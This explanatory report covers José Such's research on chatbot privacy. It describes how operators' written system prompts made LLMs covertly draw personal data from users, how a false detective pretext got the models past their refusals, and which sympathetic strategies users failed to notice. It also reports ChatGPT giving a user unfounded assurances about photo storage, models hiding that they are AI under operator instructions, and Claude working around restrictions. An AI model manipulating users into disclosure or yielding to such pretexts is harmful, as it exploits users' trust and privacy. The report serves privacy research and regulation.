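# José Such on the privacy risks of AI chatbots and how to regulate them

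## José Such's work and public statements on chatbots

José Such is a computer scientist at the Spanish National Research Council (CSIC) who studies security and privacy in systems that use artificial intelligence. His best-documented public warning is about chatbots, which converse using a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned from very large amounts of text how to generate replies. Such argues that anyone who can write plain instructions can make a chatbot covertly collect personal data, and that users often do not notice. "You don't need to know how to program or be a hacker," he said in *Beware of IA chatbots!* (2025), a press release from the Universitat Politècnica de València (UPV), where he was then a professor.

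Before turning to chatbots, Such studied older kinds of software that act on a person's behalf. In 2014 he published a survey, with Agustín Espinosa and Ana García-Fornes, of privacy in multi-agent systems, in which several programs exchange information or negotiate, often for different people. Later publications listed by the HASP Lab (Human-centred and AI Security, Ethics and Privacy), the research group Such founded, include work on autonomous systems in 2017, smart-home assistants in 2021, spoken consent for voice assistants such as Amazon Alexa in 2023, and LLMs in 2025. Over that decade, the technology changed much more than the worry that a helpful program learns things about its user and somebody else ends up with that information.

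The posts Such has held explain why several institutions announce his work. According to the biography printed with his Valencia seminar, *Human-centred AI Security, Ethics and Privacy* (Such, 2023), he was a lecturer at Lancaster University from 2012 to 2016, then rose from senior lecturer to full professor at King's College London, where he founded and directed the Cybersecurity Centre. By then he also held a part-time chair at UPV. In January 2026, when he and four co-authors published *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026), his address was INGENIO, a research centre that CSIC and UPV run jointly. The HASP Lab now gives INGENIO as its base too.

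The same biography says his research combines methods from computer science and social science, which is why his group has volunteers use chatbots and interviews users as well as attacking software. Its list of his funders includes Google, which makes AI models, and the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator.

### How a chatbot is put together

Such told UPV that his team had managed to "get between the chatbot interface and the LLM behind it".

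The user types a message into an interface, usually a web page or a phone app. The operator's software combines the message with the earlier part of the conversation and a system prompt, a set of written instructions that the user normally does not see. The operator is whoever sets up the chatbot and writes its instructions, and need not be the company that made the model. The LLM receives the combined text and generates a reply, and the interface displays only the reply.

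A bank might write a system prompt that keeps its chatbot to questions about mortgages, while a malicious operator might write one that steers every conversation towards the user's job, health and income. Users of both see a text box and a polite answer, and can't tell from the screen which instructions the chatbot has been given. The malicious operator doesn't have to break into anything or write code.

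The provider, meaning the company that supplies the model or runs the platform, also has some control, because it can train a model to refuse certain requests. Such told UPV that a model instructed to ask users for personal data will decline and answer that this is not right, but that if the operator claims to be a private detective who needs the data for a case, the model will ask for whatever the operator wants. The safeguard therefore depends on what the operator claims to be doing, which the model cannot check.

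Who can read the user's words depends on where the model runs.

| Arrangement | Who writes the instructions | Where the model runs | Who has technical access to what the user types |
|---|---|---|---|
| A provider's own chatbot, such as ChatGPT | The provider | The provider's servers | The provider |
| An operator's chatbot that calls a provider's model | The operator | The provider's servers | The operator and the provider |
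| An operator's chatbot on a downloaded model | The operator | The operator's own machines | The operator alone |
| A custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that a user has configured and can offer to others | The user who configured it | OpenAI's servers | OpenAI, and any outside service to which the custom GPT sends data |

Downloaded models are the most difficult case for Such's warning, because no provider can notice how they are being used. They are also easy to set up. King's College London's *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025) points out that many companies give outsiders access to the base models under their chatbots, and that people can adjust these without much programming knowledge. Such's team built its malicious chatbots on freely available models from Mistral and Meta. He explained that the team ran everything inside the university so that no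 volunteer's data would reach ChatGPT or any other third party. A criminal who used the same setup would also be hidden from outside providers.

Juan Carlos Carrillo, a member of Such's lab, studied how custom GPTs pass users' information to external services, and presented the work at UPV's *SPRINT Workshop on AI Security and Privacy* (2026). AI companion platforms involve still more parties. Ma and colleagues count the platform, its moderators and the people who create the characters among the parties to a seemingly private conversation.

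### The public record, from 2018 to 2026

The earliest of these statements do not mention chatbots. Sometime between 2018 and 2021, while he was a reader at King's, Such gave a talk titled *Security and Privacy in AI-based Systems* at the IIIA, CSIC's artificial intelligence institute. Its abstract describes two risks: attackers can exploit AI models and the systems that use them, and AI systems can intrude on privacy. When he spoke at INGENIO on 16 February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT's release, he had added a third risk, discrimination against particular groups of users. He spent the other half of that talk on how AI can protect people, presenting research on detecting toxic language and echo chambers online, which suggests that he did not oppose AI in general.

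His broadest statement dates from the summer of 2024, when UPV published a release about SPRINT, a project on the security and privacy of systems that use AI, ahead of an August security conference in Philadelphia. Such led the project, and INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, paid for it with European recovery funds. It began in November 2023 and was to study the data that AI models use, weaknesses such as malware that can disrupt a system, and ways to make such systems understandable to the people who use, run and build them. A study of developers who write applications for voice assistants prompted the release.

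Such granted that AI brings "many benefits in terms of functionality and convenience". But he said that new technology almost always brings new attack vectors, or ways to break into a system or misuse it. He said AI is especially exposed because the people who first developed most of its techniques did not consider adversaries who might attack those techniques or "take advantage of them".

This claim is plausible as history, since researchers built many of the standard methods to recognise images or predict text and assumed that users would cooperate. It fits today's commercial LLMs less well, because their makers expect abuse and train the models to refuse some of it. In Such's detective example, the model does refuse at first. The example supports a narrower claim, that developers have thought about adversaries but have not yet stopped them.

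In the talks, the attacker mostly targets the AI system, but in the 2025 chatbot study the attacker owns the system and targets the person using it. The 2024 wording covers both, since an operator who instructs an LLM to pry is taking advantage of it, but the two problems require different evidence. At the SPRINT workshop in 2026, Josep Domingo Ferrer, a computer scientist at Universitat Rovira i Virgili in Tarragona, argued that most attacks meant to extract training data from models seem less effective in the real world than the research literature suggests. If he is right, that weakens one common argument about AI and privacy, which King's repeated in its release, that models memorise personal information. It does not weaken Such's warning about malicious chatbots, because users give those chatbots the information directly.

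UPV published that warning on 9 July 2025 in a release announcing a randomised trial with 502 participants, which the team was to present at the USENIX Security Symposium in Seattle in August. The release remains the fullest statement of Such's views on chatbots. Besides remarking on how little skill the trick takes, he said that users notice something odd under some strategies, but that when a chatbot exploits the social side of conversation they "follow the conversation naturally" and may reveal very sensitive things. He also put the blame on people, saying that "it is not AI that decides to behave maliciously" but a human who makes it do so.

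The same month's newsletter from VRAIN, UPV's artificial intelligence institute, carried a second item about him (*Newsletter julio 2025*, 2025). It credited Such with leading an international group of 16 experts who had identified four great challenges for AI that respects privacy, and said these would set the worldwide research agenda on privacy in AI for years to come. *Grand Challenges in Human-Centered Privacy* (Abu-Salma, Anthonysamy and colleagues, 2025) appears to be the paper behind this item, and it lists Such among 16 authors in alphabetical order. However, its abstract describes the outcome of an expert meeting on human-centred privacy in general and does not mention AI.

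King's then issued its own release on the chatbot trial on 14 August 2025, during the Seattle symposium. Such presented the subject again at the SPRINT workshop in Valencia, held from 11 to 13 March 2026, under the title "Malicious AI manipulates users to Reveal Personal Information". An official from the Spanish data protection agency sat on the workshop's panel, and one from the Dutch authority gave a talk.

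Such's most recent statement concerns people who form romantic relationships with chatbots. On 8 July 2026, the partners in a study that interviewed 17 of these people announced the research in UPV's *Romantic relationships with AI evolve in a similar way to human ones* (2026). AlphaGalileo, a research news service, carried an English version under the same title. In it, Such, the lead researcher, says that many of these relationships develop as human ones do, with "intimacy, trust, emotional dependence or even a break-up". This remark is about attachment, does not mention malicious operators, and is much milder than what he had said the summer before.

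### Whose words are whose

UPV and King's College London announced the chatbot trial five weeks apart and credited it differently. UPV called it a study by UPV and King's, wrote that Such had carried it out with Carrillo, Xiao Zhan and William Seymour, and quoted only Such. King's called it "a new study by King's College London", quoted only Zhan and Seymour, and mentioned neither Such nor UPV. The paper lists Zhan first, then Carrillo, Seymour and Such. In computer science, the first author usually did most of the work and the last is often the senior researcher. Each university therefore had some reason to feature its own people, but either announcement alone gives a lopsided impression of the team.

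The English-language press could easily repeat the King's version. In *‘Malicious’ AI chatbots want to trick people into revealing private information*, her report for Euronews, Desmarais credited "researchers from King's College London" and quoted only Seymour. Seymour also made the call for regulators and platforms to introduce early audits and tighter rules. The figure that malicious chatbots drew out up to 12.5 times more personal information is from King's too, while UPV wrote only "significantly more". Such co-authored the paper and may well agree with both the call and the figure, but neither is a quotation from him.

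Even the UPV release needs some care. Its most dramatic sentence, about a malicious chatbot in the hands of a hacker, a cyberterrorist or a highly authoritarian state, is outside the quotation marks, so it should be attributed to the university's press office, not to Such. The opening names ChatGPT, Bard, Llama and Bing Chat as examples of the technology, which could give the impression that the team tested all four, but of these only Llama was in the trial. The English title uses "IA", the Spanish abbreviation for artificial intelligence, which suggests that the release was translated. The meaning of Such's English quotations is therefore safer to rely on than their exact wording.

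Interviews might have settled some of this, but few in the Spanish or British press seem to quote Such directly. Newspapers mostly take his words from press releases. El Punto Crítico's *Revelará estudio dinamica afectiva entre usuarios e Inteligencia Artificial* (2026), for instance, reprints a news agency's article containing the same sentence about intimacy and break-ups that the universities had sent out three weeks earlier. When Spanish radio covered the study in Onda Cero's *¿Se puede enamorar alguien de la Inteligencia Artificial?* (2026), the guest was a co-author, José Luis Martín Navarro. Press offices have thus selected most of the published quotations from Such, and it is hard to find one in which he answers a sceptical question.

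Other remarks from July 2026 cannot be clearly attributed to one person. The headline matter of Gestión's *Cuando la IA te pide matrimonio* (2026) quotes a researcher, without giving a name, as saying that the team had meant to study privacy risks but realised it first had to understand the romantic use of AI. Europa Press' *Las relaciones románticas con la IA pasan por etapas similares* (2026) attributes to "researchers" the warning that many platforms are designed to respond with empathy and can use personal information. *Privacy in Human-AI Romance*, a public summary of the study from Such's HASP Lab, is written in the first person plural and urges designers and policymakers to rethink privacy protections. According to a note at the end, the lab wrote it with the help of ChatGPT.

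## Malicious chatbots and whether users notice them

Such claims that building a malicious chatbot takes only written instructions, and that users tend not to notice that a chatbot is malicious if it behaves like a sympathetic listener. The two claims are more worrying together. A con artist who charms secrets out of people can only talk to so many victims in a day, while a chatbot can hold thousands of conversations at once, and if Such is right, the person running it needs neither charm nor technical training.

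The main evidence for both claims is the trial that his team presented in Seattle and reported in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025).

### How the trial worked

The team built twelve chatbots by combining four sets of instructions with three freely available models. Two of the models were versions of Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable values that a model learns in training). The third was a Mistral model with 7 billion. One set of instructions produced a benign chatbot, which simply chatted with the user. The other three produced malicious ones:

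- The direct chatbot openly asked for personal information in every exchange.
- The user-benefit chatbot first gave the user something useful, such as a reading list, and then asked. People often trade privacy for convenience, and this strategy relied on that habit.
- The reciprocal chatbot also helped and asked, but it added sympathy. It accepted the user's feelings without judging them, told short stories about other people's experiences and promised confidentiality.

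As in Such's detective example, a false pretext overcame all three models' refusals.

The team recruited 600 people through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and paid each of them $4 for about 20 minutes. It then dropped 98 who had failed attention checks, hardly used the chatbot or ticked the same answer throughout the questionnaire. The team had randomly assigned the remaining 502 to the twelve chatbots, with 40 to 45 people on each, and let them talk about anything they liked.

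Participants knew beforehand only that the study was about their experience of using a chatbot. They chatted, filled in a questionnaire about privacy and trust, and then read an explanation of the study's real purpose, after which they could withdraw themselves and their data. A university ethics board approved this mild deception. If participants had known the real purpose from the start, the study would have measured how people behave just after being warned.

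To measure disclosure, the team used NuExtract, an LLM specialised in extracting facts from text, to search each conversation for 103 kinds of personal information, from names to credit card numbers. A participant's score was the number of items it found. One of the researchers also coded 60 conversations by hand. The two sets of results agreed at 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, which is good enough for comparing groups. The score doesn't reflect how sensitive or accurate the information is, so a hobby counts as much as an illness, and a false name as much as a real one.

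### What people gave away

| Chatbot | Amount of personal information | Conversations in which users showed discomfort | Share of the 40 confirmed cases of fake data | Perceived privacy risk | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Least, mostly close to zero | No figure given | 7.5% | Lower than direct and user-benefit | Higher than direct and user-benefit |
| Direct | Most, level with user-benefit | 33.6% | 40% | Higher than benign and reciprocal | Lower than benign and reciprocal |
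| User-benefit | Most, level with direct | 19% | 42.5% | Higher than benign and reciprocal | Lower than benign |
| Reciprocal | More than benign, less than the other two | None reported | 10% | Lowest of the malicious chatbots | No significant difference from benign |

The user-benefit chatbot collected no more than the direct one, although the team had expected it to collect the most. This may be because the two behaved alike in practice. In 54.1% of its conversations, the direct chatbot helped the user before asking for anything, though nobody had told it to.

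Surprisingly, the reciprocal chatbot, which worries Such most, collected less information than the two blunter ones. This is easy to miss because the paper's abstract calls social strategies "the most effective", a phrase King's College London repeated. Zhan and colleagues are clearer in their discussion of the study's limits, where they write that reciprocal chatbots "elicit less but more truthful data". "Most effective" therefore means that the chatbot collected a fair amount of information while prompting few lies and little suspicion. For a fraudster trying to answer a bank's security questions, that is probably more useful than a larger amount of less truthful data.

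The lies also inflate the scores of the other two chatbots. Some people told them that the name they were giving was made up, and others would say only that they came from Europe or a small city. The totals include invented answers, so the reciprocal chatbot's true disadvantage is smaller than the raw counts suggest, though nobody knows by how much.

The team checked who had lied by comparing what people told the chatbot with details Prolific already had on file, such as age and country. It sampled 70 participants who admitted giving fake data and could check 41, of whom 40 had done so. Of another 70 who said they had been honest, it could check 20, and 17 matched their records. The results are reassuring overall, but the three mismatches mean that some of the "truthful" data was false.

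Most of what people revealed was fairly ordinary. They most often shared their age, hobbies and country, followed by gender, nationality and job title. They shared health conditions and income less often. Such's remark that users "may end up revealing very sensitive information" describes some conversations but not the typical one.

The larger Llama model drew out significantly more personal information than either of the smaller models. Its users were more likely to say that it asked for too much, but they rated it no differently on risk or trust.

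The researchers also gave 50 new people a plain web form that promised a more personal chatbot in return for their details. Only 12 gave any information. Three filled in every field, and all three lied. On the larger Llama, 39 of 40 people disclosed something to the user-benefit chatbot, and 40 of 43 did so to the reciprocal one. This comparison is less clean than the main trial, because people could skip the form with a button but had no such button for a chatbot's questions. But the difficulty of skipping a question in mid-conversation is part of what makes a chatbot useful to someone collecting data.

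### Where "12.5 times" comes from

The figure of "up to 12.5 times more" personal information in King's release does not appear in the text of the paper. King's does not explain which chatbots the figure compares or what it counts.

The 12.5 figure probably comes from dividing the average number of items in one malicious group by the average in a benign group. "Up to" implies that this was the largest of several such ratios. Zhan and colleagues mention in an appendix that the user-benefit and reciprocal chatbots on the larger Llama were the most successful at drawing out information, so the figure may belong to one of those two. This is a guess, and it would be wrong to quote the figure as the effect of sympathy, because the reciprocal strategy collected less than the others overall.

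Even if the arithmetic is right, a small change in what people told the benign chatbot would change the ratio a lot, because they told it almost nothing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people in the benign group disclosed an average of 0.8 items and people in a malicious group disclosed 10. The ratio is 12.5. If each person in the benign group had disclosed one more item, the ratio would have fallen to 5.6, with no change in the malicious group's average.

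People mention more personal details outside a laboratory. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), a study of people's conversations with ordinary ChatGPT, found locations in 12.9% of turns, information about family or friends in 12.8% and health information in 11.7%. Someone with a real problem has more reason to describe it than a paid volunteer making small talk. A malicious chatbot would also receive the details people volunteer, so it might well collect more in total in real life than in a laboratory, but the ratio of what it collects to what a benign chatbot collects would probably be smaller.

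The paper plots the spread of scores for each strategy but doesn't give averages, so there is no typical multiple to quote in place of 12.5. It does show that every malicious strategy beat the benign chatbot, and differences that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand trials. UPV's "significantly more" is vaguer than the King's figure but much easier to defend.

### Why sympathy aroused so little suspicion

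The malicious chatbots all asked for personal data about equally often. What differed was how the questions fitted into the conversation.

One participant told a user-benefit chatbot about wanting to change jobs because of awkward colleagues and poor pay. The chatbot asked what had happened with the colleagues and, in the same message, asked for the participant's name and age. The participant had hoped for questions about skills, and repeated the original request to return to the topic. Another was talking about siblings and childhood memories when the chatbot suddenly asked for contact information. A user of the direct chatbot wrote, "I felt like I was being interrogated."

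The reciprocal chatbot asked questions that a friend might ask. When one participant wanted honeymoon advice, it asked how the couple had met. The answer included how old they had been, when and where the wedding would take place, and that the participant's mother opposed the marriage. The question doesn't look like a request for data, because it fits the topic and most people would think it rude not to answer.

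Psychologists have long known that people tend to respond to a personal disclosure with one of their own, even when a machine goes first. *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026) reviews experiments in which users disclosed more after a computer had "disclosed" something about itself, and notes that the benefits depend on whether the machine's disclosure seems relevant and appropriate. This is consistent with the trial, in which a few participants found the reciprocal chatbot's stories "inauthentic", and one asked why it wanted the information at all, adding, "You're just an AI."

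Several users were well aware that the reciprocal chatbot was asking personal questions, but they seem to have missed the purpose of the questions. One said that it asked politely and about nothing too sensitive, and added, "I didn't really mind".

The trial measured only indirectly whether participants noticed that a chatbot was malicious. The questionnaire covered perceived risk, trust, and whether the chatbot's questions seemed excessive, relevant and justified, but not whether participants thought somebody had designed the chatbot to collect their data. Such's statement that users "do not realise this" is therefore an inference from their lack of alarm, as is the similar statement in HASP Lab's *Malicious LLMs deceive people*, a public summary written with ChatGPT's help. The inference is reasonable, because if participants had recognised the chatbot's purpose, more of them would surely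 have lied to it, as they did to the direct one.

People who are looking for manipulation can often find it. In *ChatbotManip* (2025), annotators read conversations in which researchers had told LLMs to manipulate, and identified manipulation in about 84% of them. The study covered tactics such as guilt-tripping and did not focus on personal data, but it suggests that users' failure to notice has a lot to do with having no reason to look.

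### Whether writing is really enough

The trial supports Such's claim about skill in one important respect. The team changed the models' behaviour with written instructions alone, without retraining them or altering their code.

However, security researchers who knew the psychology of privacy well wrote those instructions. They ran five rounds of pilot studies with 130 people and revised the wording after the early rounds. They also set up a web page and ran the models on university machines, which takes technical knowledge, although a platform that hosts chatbots can do this work for an operator. HASP Lab says that "basic AI design skills" are enough, which is a slightly higher bar than Such sets. The team did not test his version directly by asking people with no training to build a malicious chatbot. A clumsy amateur might well produce something closer to the direct chatbot, which a third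 of its users visibly disliked.

### How far the results carry

Everyone in the trial had completed at least 500 tasks in online studies, with an approval rate of 98% or more. Such people are used to answering strangers' questions for money, and they may have trusted the chatbot because it came from a university. Zhan and colleagues accept that this trust may have had some influence, but they point out that participants did not know the study's purpose and that reactions differed sharply between chatbots. Many people also lied to the chatbot about facts they had already given Prolific, which suggests they did not feel completely safe. Participants said they would be about as willing to tell ChatGPT the same things.

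These replies are convincing about the comparison between strategies. Trust in the university would have raised disclosure in all the groups, so it can't explain why people lied more to one chatbot than to another. The replies are less convincing about the absolute amounts people disclosed. Paid volunteers might say much more than someone who comes across an unknown chatbot online, and much less than a lonely person who talks to the same companion every night.

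Each participant had only one conversation, so the trial cannot show whether suspicion grows or fades over time. *Tailored to you* (2026) followed people using non-malicious chatbots for five days. Those whose chatbot used summaries of earlier conversations may have shared more pieces of personal information than the others, but they did not report disclosing more. If this result holds up, people are poor judges of how much they tell a chatbot with a memory, and a malicious one would be harder to notice.

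The trial is also limited by its choice of models. It did not test ChatGPT, Bard or Bing Chat, which UPV named in its release; these were chatbots that participants had used before the trial (95.5% had tried ChatGPT). The researchers also gave their instructions to GPT-4o, then OpenAI's current model, using made-up user messages, and its replies closely resembled those of the models in the trial. This shows that a commercial model could be prompted to ask for personal information, but not how real people would have answered it.

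The team did not publish the conversations because of the same privacy concern that led it to use downloaded models, even though participants had agreed that it could share anonymised versions. Removing names and addresses was not enough, because a stranger could find someone on LinkedIn from the year of a doctorate, a promotion and a later move into industry. Participants who withheld their names may therefore have protected themselves less than they thought.

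Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) at Tsinghua University in Beijing ran a follow-up study, *Power of Words*, in which 84 people in China talked to chatbots based on GPT-4o. All of the chatbots had a hidden instruction to collect personal information, but only some used manipulative strategies. The manipulative chatbots obtained personal information in 97.3% of conversations, compared with 54.8% for the others. When the researchers wanted one particular kind of information, the rates were 61.7% and 20.2%. The manipulative chatbots also obtained some phone numbers and other identifying details, which Such's team had had little success in collecting. Participants did not detect the manipulation, and rated the chatbots that used it as more empathetic and trustworthy.

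The study is good support for Such's second claim, from another country and with a commercial model. However, the participants were mostly young and technically trained, and the researchers did not check whether the answers were true. At least one user recognised the risk when a chatbot tried to get their personal ID number, and took countermeasures. The fieldwork took place in November 2024, so it provides little evidence about newer models.

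Nobody seems to have repeated either experiment on the models of 2026. The closest recent evidence is about a different kind of concealment. *RealityTest* (2026) examined whether models admit to being AI when a user asks. Without special instructions, they did so in 75% to 91% of interactions. When the operator's instructions forbade it, the rate dropped to between 3% and 27%, even though the researchers had picked the best-performing models. A written instruction can thus still make a good model hide something important from a user. These results don't show whether a false pretext would also get today's models to collect personal data, and their makers have had two years to train them against this. If the pretext does work, the larger Llama's results suggest that a more capable model will be better at collecting the data.

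## Whether the danger lies with bad actors or with ordinary chatbots

In both experiments, the chatbots pried because somebody had told them to. Based on his own team's trial, Such told UPV that a human makes the AI behave maliciously, rather than the AI deciding to.

The benign and malicious chatbots in the trial ran on the same models and differed only in their instructions. The models pried only after someone lied to them, so whoever wrote the instructions is the obvious person to hold responsible.

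This is a good argument about the chatbots in the trial, but a weaker one about chatbots in general. The trial shows that a person with bad intentions is enough to make a chatbot pry, but it doesn't show that such a person is always needed. Although the benign chatbot collected almost nothing, it was talking to paid volunteers who had little reason to confide in it.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the company's model Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around restrictions to reach data, neither of which Anthropic had intended. These incidents cast some doubt on the broader claim that AI does not decide to misbehave. However, they had minimal real-world impact and were not attempts to extract users' secrets, so they have little bearing on the misbehaviour Such was discussing.

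According to UPV's release, the possible culprits range from authoritarian states with considerable resources to anyone with bad intentions and a minimal knowledge of LLMs. All of them could use much the same instructions, but they would differ more in reach. An amateur has to find people willing to talk to the chatbot, while a state could pay for a polished app, advertise it, and match what people say against records it already holds.

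The list does not include a company that simply sells a friendly chatbot, but Such and four colleagues studied chatbots of that kind in the paper on romantic relationships that they published six months later.

### Seventeen people and their AI partners

Ma and colleagues interviewed 17 adults who were or had been in a romantic relationship with a chatbot. Seven lived in China, seven in the United States and three elsewhere. The interviews lasted 48 minutes on average. The team also examined the 14 platforms these people had used, which ranged from companion apps such as Nomi.ai to general chatbots such as ChatGPT.

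Only one of the 17 had set out to date an AI. A woman who asked ChatGPT for workout advice began talking to it about her unhappy marriage, and later ordered rings and held a wedding ceremony with the chatbot. Another consulted ChatGPT about a legal case and noticed that it had started "sharing more emotional things".

All 17 said that they became more open as they grew closer to their AI partners. One man's early conversations were mostly about the chatbot itself, "herself and her mind", and in return he offered his first name, his age and perhaps his country. Later he found it hard to think of anything he wouldn't tell his partner. The trial's reciprocal chatbot, following instructions, had encouraged disclosure in a similar way to those early conversations.

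Four participants stayed fairly reserved. The other 13 disclosed personal details, including sexual experiences, traumatic memories, medical conditions, finances, political opinions and where they lived. These details are far more intimate than the ages and hobbies that people mostly gave the malicious chatbots.

Several of them trusted the chatbot more than they would trust a person, because it could not gossip about them or take revenge after a break-up. A man in Russia said of his AI partner that "he will never use this information for his own purposes". That may well be true of the chatbot, but the company behind it has its own purposes. Ma and colleagues describe AI partners as both trusted insiders and proxies for the platform that collects the data. They found that users negotiated their privacy with the AI partner but knew little about the platform.

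The study's clearest example involves a young woman in China who wanted to send ChatGPT a photograph of herself but told it she was worried about privacy. The chatbot answered that she had no need to worry, that it would not store the picture and that it would never force her. She then shared a photograph of herself by the sea in a new dress.

ChatGPT may simply have produced the sort of reply a considerate partner would give, and nothing in the study suggests that anyone had instructed it to obtain a photograph. But whether the picture was stored depended on OpenAI's systems and the woman's settings, so the chatbot had no basis for making promises about it. She said the setting that stops the company from training its models on her conversations was "hidden away in a corner", and that she felt as if she had been deceived all along.

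The man in Russia had the opposite experience on Character.ai, a role-play platform. He stopped sending pictures of his face because the chatbot told him he couldn't attach a real person. That sounds like a platform rule delivered in a character's voice. If so, a provider can make a warm chatbot discourage disclosure.

### What they feared and what they did about it

The most common fear, which 11 participants mentioned, was that other people, especially friends, relatives or colleagues, would see their conversations. Seven worried about what the platform did with their data. Six were uneasy about the chatbot remembering or finding out too much, and one man said it would be scary if his chatbot partner suddenly used his real name. A woman in China feared that somebody might report her for expressing political dissatisfaction, so a state can be a worry even when it has not built a malicious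 chatbot.

Nine participants protected their own or other people's identities by playing a character, giving friends false names or masking faces in photographs. Seven kept the relationship separate from the rest of their lives, for instance by using separate accounts, and one of them ran her AI partner in a local environment. Five used data settings or other means to control what the platform could do with their conversations.

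These precautions often failed. Several people admitted that they revealed real details about themselves in the role-play as their trust grew. One man could delete his chat history only by deleting the character, and a woman who had closed her account with another app kept getting promotional texts from it. Many did not want to delete anything, even after a break-up, because the history was all that remained of the relationship.

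Better information would not have changed everyone's behaviour either. One woman, who seems to have understood the trade-off well, believed that she could have either privacy or her AI partner and said, "I'm gonna choose her over privacy every single day."

### What 17 interviews can show

Interviews like these are good evidence that something happens and how. If the woman's account is accurate, the case of the photograph alone shows that a chatbot can talk someone out of a privacy worry without a malicious operator behind it. After 14 interviews the researchers were hearing the same themes again, and three more produced nothing new, so they probably found the main concerns of people like those they interviewed.

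It is unknown how common any of this is. Ma and colleagues recruited participants through Reddit, Discord and the Chinese social network RedNote, or approached people who had already talked publicly about their relationships. They accept that this may have left out more private users. Several people declined to take part after consulting their AI partners, while two said they had joined because theirs encouraged them.

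The study also had no comparison group. All 17 interviewees disclosed more as they grew closer to the chatbot, but interviews can't show whether closeness led them to disclose more or whether people with a lot to confide seek out warm chatbots in the first place. The evidence is limited to what people remembered and were willing to tell a stranger. Some of it is hearsay, such as one woman's report, based partly on other users' accounts, that an app switched on cameras without permission.

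A larger survey suggests that many people without AI partners also confide in chatbots. In DuckDuckGo's *Survey* of American adults in June 2026, a third of all users, and 56% of AI enthusiasts, said they tell chatbots things that they keep from other people. DuckDuckGo markets itself on privacy, so it has an interest in this result. Only 14% said they mostly or completely trust large AI companies to protect their data, so many people must be confiding in products whose makers they don't trust.

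### What providers do with the conversations

Some providers pay people to read users' conversations. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, citing leaked documents, that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes whole conversations, and rate the chatbot's replies. The contractors do not see usernames, and OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information beforehand but acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models.

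The contractors' purpose was quite different from a fraudster's. Among other things, they were training ChatGPT to flatter people less and to stop presenting itself as human, which might make people less likely to confide in it. But a missing username gives people only limited protection, as Such's team recognised when it decided not to publish its own transcripts.

Advertising gives companies a more direct reason to want personal information. Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (2026) found that Meta's privacy policy makes an especially broad claim to user data. Meta says it can use conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI, to personalise content and advertisements across its services. It makes an exception for advertisements based on certain sensitive topics, including health, politics and religion. However, it is hard to see how this would work in a long conversation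 that covers an illness, a divorce and a debt. Google and OpenAI are also exploring ways to advertise in their chatbots.

One of the 17 participants believed this was already happening to her, because she had received shopping recommendations that reflected recent chats with her AI partner. It could have been a coincidence, and the study did not trace where the recommendations came from.

Companies are also collecting more than what people type. In August 2026, OpenAI announced an optional feature that lets ChatGPT keep a record of the apps and websites a person uses. A month earlier, Google said it would train its AI systems on photographs and other material people upload through Search, unless they opt out.

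Some policies are much more protective than others. Apple handles requests on the user's own device when it can, and says it cannot see the content of those it sends to its servers. Meta has begun to offer an "Incognito Chat" that stores no data. But a chatbot that stores no data cannot remember its user, which is a problem for someone with an AI partner. Many participants valued being remembered.

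Axios' *AI+* (2025) noted that OpenAI might keep a copy of a temporary chat for up to 30 days, and that conversations with ChatGPT lack the legal confidentiality of a consultation with a doctor or lawyer.

The participants' main fear, that others would read their conversations, has come true for some users of ordinary chatbots. Nolan reported in *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot* (2025) that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 Grok chats, including medical and psychological questions and at least one password. A year later, *Some Claude Chats Are Searchable on Google* (2026), a post on the security blog Schneier on Security, drew attention to a similar problem with Claude. The Grok users had pressed a "share" button, perhaps to send a conversation to one other person, and their chats were exposed without a malicious operator or a break-in.

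### Whether Such's two positions conflict

The romance study is consistent with Such's view that humans are responsible. A company can make its chatbot warm because customers like warm chatbots, without any malice and without the chatbot deciding anything, but people still chose the design, the training and the rules about data. The study does rule out the conclusion that a chatbot is safe as long as nobody has told it to pry.

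Such does not seem to think that only criminals are a privacy risk. His team kept its volunteers' data away from ChatGPT, which suggests that they saw a risk in ordinary chatbots too. He doesn't seem to have changed his mind between the two studies, since recruitment for the interviews began in April 2025, three months before UPV published his warning about malicious chatbots.

The disagreement is more about what counts as the danger. If it is fraud or blackmail, malicious operators are clearly worse, because they want the data to do harm and hide that purpose. Large providers, by contrast, publish privacy policies and usually offer some way to delete data. If the danger is that a very intimate record exists under someone else's control, ordinary chatbots are probably the larger problem, because they have far more users, some of whom talk to them for years.

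Commercial pressure could also make ordinary chatbots behave more like malicious ones. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital rights group, told Axios that the more a system knows about someone, the easier it becomes to make "escalating requests for private details in a way that feels natural". This resembles the reciprocal strategy, except that a business would be using it instead of a fraudster. Bogen was warning about an incentive, though, and neither the Axios article nor the interviews show a major provider telling its chatbot to do this.

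A malicious operator could most easily take advantage of a chatbot's warmth on a companion platform. Ten of the 14 platforms that Ma and colleagues examined let users create lasting characters and share them with others, and eight of the participants had fallen for characters that already existed on a platform. A character's creator does not necessarily see its conversations, and participants complained instead that creators could withdraw or sell a character at any time. One woman wrote a farewell story for her partner after she learned that its creator had sold the character. If the buyer can also rewrite the character's instructions, a malicious buyer would start with users who already trust it.

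## Platform checks and what regulators and providers should do

A platform that lets outside developers build chatbots for its users can check what those developers are doing. Before ChatGPT existed, Such's group began measuring how well these checks work on Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa.

### Skills, permissions and privacy policies

Outside developers extend Alexa by writing skills, which are applications that users start by voice to do things like order a taxi or hear a fact about cats. A skill needs the user's permission to access certain details from their Amazon account, such as a home address or phone number. Amazon also requires the skill's developer to publish a privacy policy that covers the data.

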